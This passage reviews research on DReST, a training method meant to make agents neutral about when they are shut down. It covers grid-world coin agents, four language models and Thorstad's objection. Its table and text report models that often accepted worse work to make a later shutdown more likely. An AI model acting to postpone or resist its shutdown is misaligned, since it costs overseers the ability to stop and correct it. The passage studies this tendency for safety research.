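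*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reported success with DReST in simple agents in grid worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then applied the method to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Some of their agents collected coins in grids with a button that postponed the end of the episode. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always chose the same episode length in a given grid, while those trained with DReST varied it. In new grids, the DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they had chosen, by 11% with one algorithm and 17% with another. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept these agents from memorising the training grids.

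The paper's first version, in April 2026, also reported that a language model had become almost perfectly neutral. In October, Cullen and colleagues found that the order of the options had partly produced some of their language-model results. The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* randomises the order and uses four larger models. These models still learned to vary the length they chose, but their results were weaker on a harder test. In that test, they could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting worse work, which a neutral agent should always refuse to do. In one case, accepting raised the average score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowered the score by 2 points no matter when the shutdown came.

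| Model | Paid for a later shutdown after ordinary training | After DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The last two columns come from a follow-up test in which paying raised the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. DReST moved every model in the intended direction, but all four still paid most of the time in the main test. Random answering cannot explain the whole effect, because it would pull the rates towards 50% and two models fell below that. The models still influenced the time of shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the work. But these were choices between written options, and no experiment has yet tested whether DReST makes an idle agent more active.

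In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that longer episodes are often better because an agent can do more good in them. In a grid where pressing the button gives access to more coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, regardless of how many more coins it could collect. Cullen and colleagues count such an agent as fully useful because they judge it against the best possible result for the episode length it chose. They chose this measure because an agent that always chose the longer episode might also resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is too weak to justify losing so much performance.

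The loss has no upper limit. Suppose the late score in the example from the language-model test were 900 instead of 9, and the agent still had to give up 2 points. Giving them up would raise the average from about 317 to 674, but a neutral agent would still refuse.
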